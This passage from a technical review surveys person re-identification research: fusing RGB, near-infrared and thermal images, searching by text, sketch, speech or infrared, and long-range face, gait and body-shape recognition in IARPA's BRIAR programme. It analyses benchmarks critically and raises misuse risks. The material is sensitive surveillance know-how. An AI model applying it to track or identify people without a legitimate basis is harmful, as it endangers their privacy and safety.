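FUSE reaches 81.4% mAP on RGBNT201. Most of its improvement came from the frequency split, which works on each sensor separately. The model scored 76.0% with neither the frequency split nor the exchange between sensors, 77.2% with only the exchange, 79.7% with only the frequency split, and 80.8% with both. An extra loss that makes the sensors' average frequency spectra more alike added the remaining 0.6 points.

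### Weighted experts and written descriptions

*DeMo* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates what only one sensor shows from what several share, which neither exchange does. It uses seven learned queries. Three collect features from one sensor each, three from a pair of sensors each, and one from all three sensors. Each query's result goes through its own small network, called an expert, and the model weights the experts according to the images, so it can rely less on the colour image in a dark scene. This mixture of experts brought mAP to 79.0%. A good part of that gain came from adding back the features from before the separation, without which mAP was 76.8%.

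*IDEA* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) adds text. Qwen-VL, a model that can describe pictures, writes a caption for every image, then extracts eight attributes such as gender and belongings and puts them into a fixed template. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a vector, which a small network converts into an extra token in the image's sequence. IDEA also learns where to sample the images for detail, and the sampling points tend to move towards the head, bag and shoes. It reaches 80.2% mAP, or 74.5% without the text. An operator would also need to caption every image stored in the gallery.

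Captions can also introduce mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Object Re-Identification with Dual Semantic Guidance and Global-Local Mutual Modulation*, note that a captioning model may give clothing colours for a thermal image, which doesn't record colour. The three captions of one person can then contradict each other. They instead generate a single caption from an image that blends all three sensors. Their model reaches 82.6%, slightly ahead of two other recent models in their comparison, NEXT (82.4%) and MDReID (82.1%).

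### What the fusion itself adds

The published scores have risen by about nine points from TOP-ReID to FUSE, but so have the scores of the models without their fusion modules:

| Model | Starting weights | mAP without its modules | mAP of the complete model | Rank-1 of the complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-ReID | ImageNet | 62.9 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| DeMo | CLIP | 70.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| IDEA | CLIP | 70.3 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
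| FUSE | CLIP | 76.0 | 81.4 | 86.1 |

Without its special modules, FUSE beats the complete TOP-ReID by 3.7 points. It also beats DeMo and IDEA by more than five points when they are stripped of theirs. All three start from CLIP, so the training recipe evidently matters a great deal. Pretraining also matters, as it does for models that use only colour images. When DeMo started from an ordinary ViT instead of CLIP, it scored 73.7%, only 1.4 points above TOP-ReID.

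*SafeRank-ReID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed similarities separately for each of the three sensors, using embeddings from a well-trained recent model, ProxyTTT, and simply averaged them. This reached 82.5% mAP, more than TOP-ReID, DeMo, IDEA or FUSE. Giving each sensor a learned weight based on its image quality, an idea also used in systems that combine face and gait, added only 0.25 points.

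These comparisons are not controlled, because the models differ in their starting weights, batch sizes and training losses. ProxyTTT was also designed for several sensors, so training its branches together may have improved them. Averaging may work so well because the training has already done much of what a fusion module would do. A fair test would train one set of branches and change only the method of combining them.

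Results also vary when somebody else trains the same model. The SafeRank-ReID researchers trained MDReID and another recent model, Signal, from their public code and scored both under a common procedure. MDReID reached 75.9% instead of the 82.1% listed by Zhou and colleagues, and Signal reached 76.0% instead of 80.3%. The common procedure bypassed parts of each model's own search method, which may explain some of the drop. Still, both drops are larger than the 2.4 points that separate DeMo from FUSE.

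The small test set adds to the uncertainty. RGBNT201 has 201 people, and only 30 of them are in the test set. If each had the same number of queries, raising one person's average precision from 0.50 to 0.86 would raise the mean by 0.36/30 = 0.012. This is 1.2 points, the whole difference between IDEA and FUSE. The ranking of the leading models could easily change with another 30 people.

The benefit of having several sensors is much clearer. In the TOP-ReID experiments, the best single sensor reached 33.4%, and joining the embeddings of three separately trained branches reached 55.9%. The extra cameras therefore added 22.5 points with the simplest form of late fusion. Colour and thermal together reached 52.6%. The three rounds of token exchange added 4.9 points to the jointly trained version.

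### When a sensor is missing

A camera can fail or have its view blocked, so researchers test models with one or two of the three images withheld. The table gives mAP on RGBNT201. The last column shows a simplified version of *MODAL* (2026), a newer model that also separates shared features from sensor-specific ones. The simplified version leaves out one module and joins the separated features end to end. The complete model does better still, averaging 3.5 points more than DeMo.

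| Sensors still available | TOP-ReID | DeMo | FUSE | MODAL (simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB and TIR | 64.3 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| NIR and TIR | 54.4 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| RGB and NIR | 51.9 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| TIR only | 35.3 | 45.6 | 39.6 | 46.8 |
| RGB only | 34.1 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| NIR only | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Average | 44.4 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 52.9 |

TOP-ReID, DeMo and FUSE score 6 to 11 points lower without the near-infrared camera and 20 to 24 points lower without the thermal camera. With near-infrared alone, all four models score within a point of each other despite their other differences, which suggests that these images hold too little information to tell the 30 people apart.

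A model that scores better with all three sensors may not score better with fewer. FUSE scores 2.4 points higher than DeMo when all three work, but slightly lower on average when any are missing. Qi and colleagues call FUSE the best in all six missing-sensor cases, but their comparison leaves out DeMo, and a model called DESANet scores higher than FUSE when only near-infrared is available (28.5% versus 26.4%).

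TOP-ReID's reconstructed tokens seem to help a little. With only a colour image, it reaches 34.1%, compared with 29.0% for a ViT trained on colour alone, and with only a thermal image it reaches 35.3%, compared with 33.4%. DeMo does better in each of these situations without reconstructing anything, but it starts from CLIP, so its better results do not show that reconstruction is unnecessary.

### When one image shows somebody else

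Mismatched images are a worse problem than missing ones because they are harder to notice. In a single query, the colour and near-infrared images might show one person while the thermal image shows another. This can happen when tracking software confuses two people who cross paths, or when the cameras' clocks drift apart. Checking image quality won't catch the error, because the wrong image may be sharp.

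Suppose the thermal image in a query for person A really shows person B. These invented similarities show what averaging does:

| Gallery image | RGB | NIR | TIR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Person B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Person A is clearly the better match in the visible and near-infrared images, but person B, who was not the target of the search, ranks first because the thermal match is so strong.

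The SafeRank-ReID study measured how much a wrong image from one sensor reduces accuracy. In a random half of the queries, it replaced one sensor's embedding with that of a different person, taken from the same camera where possible, and left the gallery unchanged. With averaging, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 62.5% mAP and from 85.3% to 61.6% Rank-1. If the unaltered queries still averaged 82.5% mAP, the altered ones must have averaged about 42.5%. Five published fusion models, including ProxyTTT and MDReID, fell to between 51% and 61% mAP.

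For 39% of queries, averaging also gave a worse ranking than the best single sensor. This negative fusion rate covers all queries, so it may include some in which all three images showed the right person. The best sensor is chosen afterwards, with the right answers known, and no working system could always pick it. Still, the rate shows that adding sensors can make a search worse.

Weighting by image quality barely helped, with 62.8% mAP. A model that learned one weight per sensor for the whole query did better, at 66.4%. SafeRank-ReID goes further and sets the weights separately for each gallery image, in five steps:

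1. Each sensor searches the gallery alone and keeps its 50 best matches. The system adds the 50 best matches of the joined embedding, which makes at most 200 candidates.
2. For every candidate and sensor, it gathers seven numbers. They include the similarity, the rank, the estimated image quality, how far the similarity departs from the sensors' average, and the share of sensors that have this candidate among their 50 best.
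3. A small transformer turns these numbers into a trust score and a conflict score, which determine how much each sensor counts for that candidate.
4. A second small transformer compares the candidates with each other and makes limited corrections to their scores.
5. If the result still looks uncertain, the system moves the scores towards those of the one sensor it estimates to be most reliable. Images outside the 200 candidates keep a simpler weighted score, so that the whole gallery has a ranking.

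The weight in the third step, for candidate *j* and sensor *m*, is

w_jm = softmax_m [q_m − βp_m + g(Δα_jm − λΔℓ_jm)].

Here *q* is the image quality and *p* is the estimated probability that the sensor shows somebody else. The terms Δα and Δℓ measure how far this candidate's trust and conflict exceed their averages over all candidates, and β and λ set how strongly suspicion counts. The factor *g* is the largest *p* among the sensors. When no image looks suspicious, *g* is close to zero and the weights depend almost entirely on quality. If the thermal weight in the example above drops to 0.1 and the other two rise to 0.45 each, person A scores 0.60 and person B scores 0.36, so the ranking is correct again.

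With the same replacements, SafeRank-ReID reached 69.4% mAP and 71.4% Rank-1, and the negative fusion rate fell to 29%. It lost 0.4 points of mAP on correct queries. The method recovered about a third of the mAP that averaging had lost, and more than half of that gain came from methods that need only one weight per sensor. Setting weights for each candidate made more difference at the top of the list, where Rank-1 was almost ten points higher than with the single-weight model. It also helped more as errors became more common, and its lead in mAP over the single-weight model grew from 3.0 to 6.8 points when every query had a wrong image.

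Detecting the conflict was essential. Removing both the training signal for it and the penalty for suspect sensors reduced mAP to 58.5%, below the result for plain averaging. Removing the fallback to a single sensor lowered mAP by only 1.3 points.

The test probably overstates how well the method works, because half of the method's training examples contained the same kind of replacement. In real tracking errors, the wrong person is usually someone nearby, the mistake lasts for several frames, and it can enter the gallery as well as the query. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements do not reproduce how such errors unfold over time. They chose the rate of one query in two to stress the models, and it is unknown how often these errors occur in a working system.

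## Searching by description, sketch or infrared image

Fusing sensors requires the query and the gallery to contain the same kinds of image, but often they have no modality in common. The query may be a witness's brief description, an artist's sketch, or the only available image of a suspect, taken at night by a camera that had switched to near-infrared, while the gallery holds colour images taken during the day. Cross-modal retrieval ranks the items in a gallery of one modality by how well they match a query in another.

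### A shared space for words and pictures

Most systems for text search use two encoders. The image encoder is usually a ViT. The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits the description into words or pieces of words, turns each into a token and produces one embedding for the whole description. The image and text embeddings have the same length, and training brings them close together when the image and the description are of the same person. The search then works as usual, with the description's embedding as the query.

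The training rule is a contrastive loss, the kind that CLIP uses. Take a batch of *B* descriptions *t* and their *B* pictures *v*, with *s* for cosine similarity:

L = −(1/B) Σ_n log [ exp(s(t_n, v_n)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(t_n, v_k)/τ) ].

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right picture among all the pictures in the batch. *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (Ye, Ji and colleagues, 2026) averages this loss with the loss for the reverse task, matching each picture to its description. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. *ROGLE* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.02.

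Suppose the description is "woman, red coat, black backpack" and the batch holds three images. The similarities here are invented:

| Image | Similarity | Similarity / τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, red coat, black backpack | 0.40 | 20 | 0.952 |
| Woman, red coat, no bag | 0.34 | 17 | 0.047 |
| Man, grey jacket, black backpack | 0.22 | 11 | 0.0001 |

The loss is −log 0.952 = 0.05, so the model has little left to learn from this example. If the embeddings barely reflected the backpack and the second image scored 0.42, the right image's probability would drop to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training pushes each wrong image away in proportion to its probability, so in the table the push on the woman without a bag is about 400 times as strong as the push on the man. With a temperature of 0.1, it would be only about three times as strong. A low temperature concentrates training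 on the wrong images that score highest, which is useful when many people look alike.

### From whole sentences to single words

CUHK-PEDES is the standard test for text search. It has 40,206 images of 13,003 people, with about two descriptions per image, averaging 23 words each. The test set has 3,074 images of 1,000 people, which researchers search using 6,156 descriptions.

A single embedding of a whole description can lose details, such as which color goes with which item. A model that registers only which words occur can't distinguish "red coat, black backpack" from "black coat, red backpack". Many models therefore also learn which words correspond to which patches of the image.

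One way to teach a model to match words to parts of a picture is to hide a word in the description. Given a picture and the text "woman, [hidden] coat, black backpack", the model has to find the coat in the picture to fill in "red". In *All in One Framework for Multimodal Re-identification in the Wild*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) added an exercise like this to a model that had not been trained on CUHK-PEDES, and its Rank-1 accuracy on that dataset rose from 21.6% to 52.4%.

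ROGLE matches sentences to regions instead, in four steps:

1. Software splits a long description into single sentences, each of which usually covers one feature, such as the hair or the shoes.
2. A segmentation model, SAM, divides the picture into regions, normally two to five once the tiny ones are gone.
3. CLIP embeds every sentence and every region, and the most similar ones form pairs.
4. The model trains with a contrastive loss on these pairs, in addition to the loss on whole pictures and whole descriptions.

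Training on whole descriptions alone gave a Rank-1 of 71.6%, training on regions alone gave 69.9%, and the two together gave 74.9%. Ignoring picture–description pairs that look mismatched raised this to 76.9%. Human annotators checked 200 of the automatically matched pairs of sentences and regions, and found that the sentence fitted the region in 87.5% of them. Jia and colleagues also tested descriptions averaging 62 words, on which ROGLE reached 78.0% and IRRA, a well-known model from 2023, reached 73.3%.

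### The best text results

These are some of the strongest results on CUHK-PEDES, with one from 2023 for comparison. The scores for RaSa and ICL come from Ye and colleagues.

| Model | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| RaSa (2023) | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| ICL (2025) | 78.2 | 69.6 |
| *CONQUER* (2026) | 77.1 | 68.8 |
| *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) | 77.9 | 72.4 |
| ROGLE (2026) | 76.9 | 69.1 |

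Rank-1 has improved little in three years. The best of the three 2026 models gains 1.4 points over RaSa and is slightly behind ICL. Jia and colleagues describe ROGLE as better than all existing methods, but their comparison leaves out ICL. mAP has improved slightly more. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* accounts for uncertainty in the training pairs, which raised its baseline's mAP by 3.6 points but its Rank-1 by only one point. At a Rank-1 of 77.9%, the first result is still wrong for about 1,360 of the 6,156 descriptions.

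CUHK-PEDES has only about three test images per person, while ICFG-PEDES, another text data set, has about twenty. On ICFG-PEDES, ICL ranks the right person first for 69.2% of descriptions, but its mAP is only 42.3%. The model often finds one picture of the person but ranks many of the others far down the list. Each description in ICFG-PEDES describes a single image, so it may mention details that other images of the same person don't show.

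All these models learned from descriptions written by people. Ye and colleagues instead had multi-modal language models, which take pictures as well as text, write three captions for each of 1.2 million pedestrian images. The captions contain errors. In one printed example, one caption describes a young woman with a microphone and another describes the same person as apparently male and holding a baton. The training therefore gives less weight to captions that seem doubtful. After further training on CUHK-PEDES images with generated captions, the model reached 64.7%, well below the 77% or 78% of the best models but far above the 47.5% of a similar method from 2023. Anyone who holds footage of pedestrians could therefore build a text search over it without paying annotators.

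### Searching colour pictures with an infrared one

A colour camera records three bands of light and an infrared camera records one, so the infrared picture has no hue. Its brightness is also a poor guide to the colour of clothes because, as Xu and Niu (2026) point out in *BIT*, near-infrared brightness depends on the material as well as the colour. Two coats that look alike by day may differ sharply in infrared, and a red coat and a blue one may look the same. A model therefore can't learn a fixed rule for converting shades of grey into colours.

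Lighting adds to the problem because surveillance cameras in infrared mode depend entirely on their own lamps, which often leave some areas too dark and others washed out, according to *MFEN* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Infrared and colour pictures still have some features in common, mostly shapes such as the outline of the body, the cut of the clothes and the edges of a bag. To find them, MFEN splits the image's features into frequency bands, as FUSE does, but it uses four bands and weights them separately for each picture. Measurements on the raw pictures support this approach, with the slowest waves making up 38% to 41% of the total wave strength in infrared pictures and 28% to 33% in colour pictures.

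MFEN also alters its training pictures by swapping the strength of the low-frequency components between a colour picture and an infrared one. Each picture takes on the other's lighting but keeps its own edges. This alone raised Rank-1 on SYSU-MM01, the main infrared-to-colour test, from 71.9% to 75.0%. Adding the frequency bands raised it to 78.4%, and adding extra losses on the frequency features raised it to 80.9%.

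BIT relies only partly on a single shared space. Its encoder first produces ordinary embeddings, which BIT uses to shortlist 50 gallery images. A second network then compares the query with each of the 50 through cross-attention in both directions, so the features of each picture depend on the other picture in the pair. For every patch of the colour picture, BIT finds the three most similar infrared patches and gives full weight only to matches that hold in both directions. If a patch has no such match, BIT keeps its best one-sided match at a fifth of the weight. A small network turns these patch scores into one score for the pair.

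An operator can't compute these pair scores in advance, because they depend on the query. The shortlist keeps the search fast, at 14 milliseconds per query compared with 10 for the model BIT builds on. But if the ordinary embeddings rank the right person's picture 51st, it misses the shortlist and the second network doesn't score it.

Results for infrared queries against colour galleries look like this, with RegDB using thermal pictures:

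| Model | Network | SYSU-MM01, Rank-1 / mAP | LLCM, Rank-1 / mAP | RegDB, Rank-1 / mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFEN | ResNet-50 | 80.9 / 76.6 | 59.0 / 65.3 | 94.1 / 90.3 |
| BIT | ViT | 80.5 / 79.8 | 66.7 / 67.2 | 93.7 / 93.5 |

In Xu and Niu's comparison, the best Rank-1 on SYSU-MM01 was 61.6% among models from 2020 and 77.8% among those from 2023, so progress has slowed here as well. The convolutional model MFEN does about as well as the transformer BIT on Rank-1, but BIT finds more of the person's remaining images. With re-ranking, a second pass that reorders the results, BIT reaches 84.4% Rank-1 and 83.6% mAP on SYSU-MM01.

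However, SYSU-MM01 is a small test, with 96 people. Researchers normally search a random selection of gallery images and average the scores over ten draws. *Dual-Edged Homogeneous-Modality Similarity* (2026), which deals with incomplete visible and infrared data, searches the entire gallery instead, so its scores can't be compared with the usual ones. LLCM has 351 test people and harder night scenes, and both models do much worse on it.

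### One model for many kinds of query

All-in-One, the 2024 model from Li and colleagues, was the first to accept colour pictures, infrared pictures, sketches and text. With it, a police force that receives a sketch one day and an infrared picture the next would not need a separate model for each. The model converts each input into tokens of the same size and passes them through one large transformer. This transformer was pretrained on captioned web images and its weights stay frozen, so only the parts before and after it are trained on re-ID data. A query can combine several inputs, because the model joins their tokens into a longer sequence.

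The researchers tested All-in-One on data sets it had not trained on. It ranked the right person first for 79.6% of colour queries on Market-1501, 57.6% of infrared queries on SYSU-MM01, 70.2% of sketches on PKU-Sketch and 53.4% of descriptions on CUHK-PEDES. Specialised models score much higher, but most of them had trained on images from the same data set as the test.

*FlexiReID* (Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supports seven kinds of search. The query can be text, a sketch, an infrared picture or any combination of them, and the gallery always holds colour pictures. FlexiReID starts from CLIP, freezes most of it and adds six experts, small networks like those in DeMo, to its layers. A router gives each expert a confidence, and the confidences add up to one. The model then activates experts in descending order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold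 of 0.6 and top confidences of 0.45 and 0.25, it uses the first two experts. If the top expert had 0.70, it would use that one alone. An extra loss discourages the router from spreading confidence across many experts, which would activate nearly all of them every time.

A fusion module combines the parts of the query through cross-attention and substitutes learned values for any missing part. Most of the gain came from the new routing and its loss, which raised Rank-1, averaged over the seven searches on CUHK-PEDES, from 80.6% with ordinary expert selection to 83.1%. Adding the fusion module raised it to 83.9%.

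| Query | CUHK-PEDES, Rank-1 | SYSU-MM01, Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 69.2 | 56.8 |
| Sketch | 84.9 | 66.4 |
| Infrared | 85.3 | 67.9 |
| Text and sketch | 87.5 | 68.7 |
| Text and infrared | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| Sketch and infrared | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| All three | 88.2 | 71.3 |

FlexiReID's sketch and infrared scores on CUHK-PEDES are misleadingly high. The data set contains neither kind of image, so Sun and colleagues generated both from the colour photographs. A generated sketch keeps the pose and outline of its photograph, unlike one drawn from a witness's memory. On SYSU-MM01, which has real infrared pictures, the infrared score drops to 67.9%, thirteen points behind MFEN. FlexiReID is also eight or nine points behind the best text models on CUHK-PEDES. Using one mostly frozen model for every kind of query evidently reduces accuracy.

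Every combination of cues in this table beats each of its parts, but the gains are small. All three cues together beat the best single cue by 3.0 points on CUHK-PEDES and 3.4 on SYSU-MM01. Even on SYSU-MM01, software produced the sketches and descriptions from the colour pictures. They could therefore supply colours that the infrared query lacked, yet adding text to infrared gained only one point.

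All-in-One offers better evidence that extra cues can help, because it reports results on PKU-Sketch, which contains hand-drawn sketches. A description alone reached 78.2% there, a sketch alone 69.8%, and both together 92.1%. A sketch shows shape and proportion, while a description can name colours. Adding a colour photograph raised the score to 93.6%, and adding a generated infrared picture as well raised it to 93.8%, but that last gain means little with only 200 people. On a version of CUHK-PEDES with sketches, text combined with a generated infrared picture scored 53.4%, the same as text alone. Extra cues thus seem to help when they add new information about the person, and a picture that software derives from another picture adds little.

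### Language models as the matcher

Re-ID researchers first used multi-modal language models to write captions. Instruct-ReID (2024) used them to write instructions for six established re-ID tasks, so that one model could handle all six. *MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to do the matching.

Their benchmark has 4,142 queries and 16,568 gallery images, 20,710 items in all, from ten existing data sets that each represent one task. For each query, the model sees four gallery images, exactly one of which shows the right person, and answers with a letter. Guessing would score 25%. The prompt explains the task, for instance that the query is thermal and the gallery is in colour. Li and colleagues tested fifteen models in this way and published the results in August 2025. These are the scores of three of the stronger ones on six of the tasks:

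| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour picture | 92.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Changed clothes | 78.6 | 67.4 | 63.0 |
| Sketch | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 |
| Text description | 82.2 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Infrared picture | 63.1 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| Thermal picture | 59.7 | 45.6 | 40.1 |

These models had no special training for the tasks, so their results for colour pictures and sketches are impressive. Their thermal and infrared results are weak, especially compared with those of the specialised models. The thermal pictures come from RegDB, where MFEN and BIT ranked the right person first about 94% of the time in a test with 206 people. GPT-4.1 had only four people to choose from and picked the right one in 59.7% of cases. The researchers examined 162 of its thermal errors and found that it often relied on small differences between jackets and did not use the way people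 walked.

Some of the other models scored at or below chance. Grok-4 scored 17.5% on partly hidden people but 75.4% on text. Some models declined to answer or returned nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge, but training a model to refuse to identify people could produce the same result. A low score therefore does not always mean that a model cannot compare the pictures.

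Newer models have since superseded all fifteen, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The format also makes the task much easier than a real search. On a set of 100 colour queries, accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 30% lower with nine gallery images than with five, while GPT-4o still performed well with as many as ten. A real gallery has thousands of images, and a model used this way has to process every one again for each query. Using it to check a shortlist from an ordinary re-ID model would be more practical.

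The study also simulated a police case in which a model receives a written description and a video clip and decides whether they match. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 87% of the true matches, but about one in four of the clips it flagged showed someone else. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the videos, and the researchers acknowledge that witnesses may not give as much detail.

### Follow-up questions and spoken descriptions

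If a description fits several gallery images equally well, a system can ask for more detail. When the top results for "woman, red coat, black backpack" are three women with different shoes, the system can ask about the shoes and add the answer to the query. Ye and colleagues classify ICL as a method that uses several rounds of interaction, so its 78.2% is not strictly comparable with the scores of models that get only one description. *CONQUER* uses the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to enrich the query at search time.

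CUHK-PEDES doesn't include live witnesses, so scores on it can't measure how well a system that questions witnesses handles one who has forgotten what shoes the person wore, or who guesses to be helpful. Questions based on the leading candidates could also influence a witness, since "Were her boots brown?" suggests what one of those candidates is wearing.

Witnesses usually speak rather than write. In *Speech-based Person Retrieval*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) released a spoken version of CUHK-PEDES, with 74,282 descriptions in 912 voices. Volunteers from 13 countries and regions read some of the existing captions aloud, and a speech synthesiser produced the rest, imitating another 289 speakers. The average description lasts 8.6 seconds.

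The obvious way to search by speech is to transcribe it and run a text search. Using transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper, RDE did best of nine text models, with a Rank-1 of 61.6%. RDE scores 75.9% on the written captions of CUHK-PEDES, so transcription errors seem to lower accuracy considerably, although differences between the two tests may explain part of the drop. Ji and colleagues match speech to images directly. Their contrastive loss treats every picture of the same person as a correct match, which encourages the model to rely on what is said rather than on the speaker's voice. The model then compares short stretches of speech with regions of the shortlisted images, since a word like "backpack" takes up only a fraction of the recording. This method reached a Rank-1 of 63.4%, against 54.0% without this comparison. It beat transcription by 1.8 points of Rank-1 but only 0.1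 points of mAP.

These recordings are an easier test than real testimony. The volunteers read finished sentences about a picture, and the researchers rejected any recording in which Whisper got more than 30% of the words wrong. A frightened caller who corrects himself halfway through would be a much harder test.

### What changes without a photograph

A search by photograph can't start until somebody has found a picture of the person, but a search by description needs only words, as in the attribute searches some police tools offer. It can start from a description given over the phone, and it can cover people who passed the cameras before anyone had a reason to look for them.

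Searching by description also changes the target from the one individual shown in a photograph to everyone who matches the description. If "woman, red coat, black backpack" fits one passer-by in 500 and 20,000 people went through a station that day, about 40 people match. The system ranks all 40, but the ranking doesn't show which of them the witness saw. She may not be among them, a possibility that the closed-set scores on CUHK-PEDES don't test. Someone with no individual in mind could also use such a query to find everyone of a certain appearance, including skin colour, which some of the generated training captions mention.

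Mistakes are also harder to catch. A reviewer with a photograph can compare the face, the build or the pattern on a bag, but a reviewer with a description can confirm only that the woman on the screen has a red coat and a black backpack, which is true of all 40. Annotators wrote the captions in CUHK-PEDES while looking at the pictures, so even a model with a perfect score on that dataset would not compensate for a witness's mistake about a colour.

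An operator who accepts a result from a description search can use that photograph as the query for ordinary re-ID, which is far more accurate and will find the person's other sightings across the cameras. If the operator picked the wrong person, the system will accurately reconstruct the movements of someone who wore a similar coat.

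## Combining face, gait and body shape at long range

A search for someone in a red coat fails once she takes it off, and models that compare whole pictures have much the same weakness. Some systems therefore try to match the body itself by combining face, gait and body shape. Much of this work comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to IARPA's fact sheet *BRIAR* (2025), the programme began in November 2021 as a 48-month effort, and its intended uses include counterterrorism, border security and protecting troops and transport facilities.

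### The conditions of the test

BRIAR's call for proposals asked for systems that could identify people from elevated platforms and from up to 1,000 metres away, as Nextgov's *IARPA Project Aims to Identify People from Drones* (2022) reported. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting data and FarSight, the system that a team led by Michigan State University built for the programme.

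The people in the data are volunteers, including students on a college campus near Chicago, according to Biometric Update's *Sprawling US intel project to improve long-distance biometrics on college campus*. Each volunteer first enrols indoors, where cameras take sharp pictures and videos from many angles. Other cameras then film them outdoors, often in different clothes, from up to 1,000 metres away or from drones up to 400 metres high, looking down at angles of up to 50 degrees. In the worst footage, the pupils of the eyes are about 15 pixels apart.

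Air turbulence adds to the blur. Pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts, so a distant face appears to ripple from frame to frame. The standard measure of turbulence strength varies a thousandfold across the recordings.

Each of the two test galleries holds a little over 200 of the people in the outdoor videos and about 670 others, with an average of about 90 photographs and 12 videos per person. FarSight combines these into one embedding per person for each trait. The task is therefore closer to searching a watch list with many images of each person than to the usual re-ID task of following a stranger from camera to camera.

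### From a distant video to three embeddings

FarSight first detects people and faces in each frame. Its main detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so the system keeps a detection only if a second detector also finds a body there. A tracker then joins the crops of each person into a track. The tracker can mix up people when they cross paths, so FarSight corrects this by storing features of each tracked body and assigning each new crop to the track it resembles most. Clothes probably help with this matching, and relying on them is harmless within a single clip.

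Next, a restoration network combines several frames to remove some of the blur from the face. It learns from clean pictures to which software has added simulated turbulence. The danger is that a restored face may look sharper but resemble somebody else, because the network has invented the missing detail. FarSight's developers therefore trained the network with two losses:

L = λ L_distill + L_face.

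Two losses train the face-restoration network. The first keeps its output close to that of an already trained restoration network, and the second penalises restored faces that a face recogniser assigns to the wrong person. On an earlier version of the BRIAR test, restoration raised the face model's verification accuracy from 62.9% to 64.1%, so most of the damage done by distance evidently remains. The network restores only the face, and the system takes gait and body shape from the original frames.

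Three separate encoders then produce the embeddings:

- **Face.** The face encoder is a ViT with an altered attention step. Distant faces are often tilted or off-centre in their crop, which confuses a model that expects the eyes in a fixed place. The encoder therefore adds a bias to the attention between patches *i* and *j*, B_ij = F(P)[d(i, j)], where *d* is the distance between the patches and *P* is the position of facial landmarks such as the eyes. When the face shifts, the bias changes with it.
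- **Gait.** Older gait models first reduced the walker to a silhouette or a stick figure. FarSight's gait encoder, BigGait, passes colour frames through DINOv2, the general-purpose vision transformer that some re-ID models also use. Each frame of 448 by 224 pixels gives 32 × 16 = 512 tokens. One branch of BigGait masks out the background, another extracts the shape of the body, and a third smooths away fine texture until something like a skeleton is left. An attention block merges the shape and the skeleton, and a smaller gait network turns the result into the embedding.
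- **Body shape.** This encoder, CLIP3DReID, learned from CLIP but does not run it during a search. CLIP labelled the training pictures with 16 pairs of opposites, such as "muscular" and "slender" or "long torso" and "short torso", and the encoder learned to align its features with these labels and with artificial 3D bodies. Such an embedding necessarily describes a person's build, and probably gives away something about weight and sex as well.

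Measures of gait and body shape overlap. BigGait has a branch for body shape, so a high gait score can reflect similar builds as well as similar walks.

### Giving a blurred face less weight

FarSight combines face, gait and body shape by late fusion. Each encoder scores the query against every person in the gallery, and a fusion module combines the three scores for each person into one. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced this module, QME, in *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition*.

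QME needs to know how far it can trust the face in a given video. Nobody has labelled the videos for quality, so a small network, the quality estimator, learns from the face model's own successes and failures. If the face model ranks the right person in place *r* for a training image, the estimator's target is

max(0, (δ − r)/(δ − 1)).

For BRIAR, δ is 20. An image's target is 1 if the correct person ranks first, 15/19 (about 0.79) if they rank fifth, and 0 if they rank twentieth or lower. For a new video, the correct person is unknown, so the estimator predicts the target from the face model's internal features.

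Two small networks, called experts, each turn the three scores into one. With *w* for the estimated face quality, the final score is

S = w S₁ + (1 − w) S₂.

During training, the first expert comes to rely on the face and the second on gait and body shape. Suppose the first expert gives weights of 0.8 to the face and 0.1 each to gait and body shape, while the second gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Real experts can learn more complicated rules than weighted averages. A drone has filmed person A from far away, the face is blurred, and the estimator sets *w* to 0.1.

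| | Face | Gait | Body shape | Plain average | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Person B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The blurred face happens to resemble B's, so a plain average ranks B first. With *w* at 0.1, the face counts for 0.17 of the final score and gait for 0.55, which puts A ahead. If the estimator had wrongly rated the face image as good and set *w* to 0.9, B would have ranked first, by 0.63 to 0.33. The ranking therefore depends on that estimate, and the same *w* applies to every person in the gallery.

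QME also replaces the triplet loss with one that suits the single threshold of an open-set search:

max(0, S_stranger) + max(0, 3 − S_match),

which pushes strangers' scores below 0 and true matches above 3, whoever the query shows.

### What FarSight achieves

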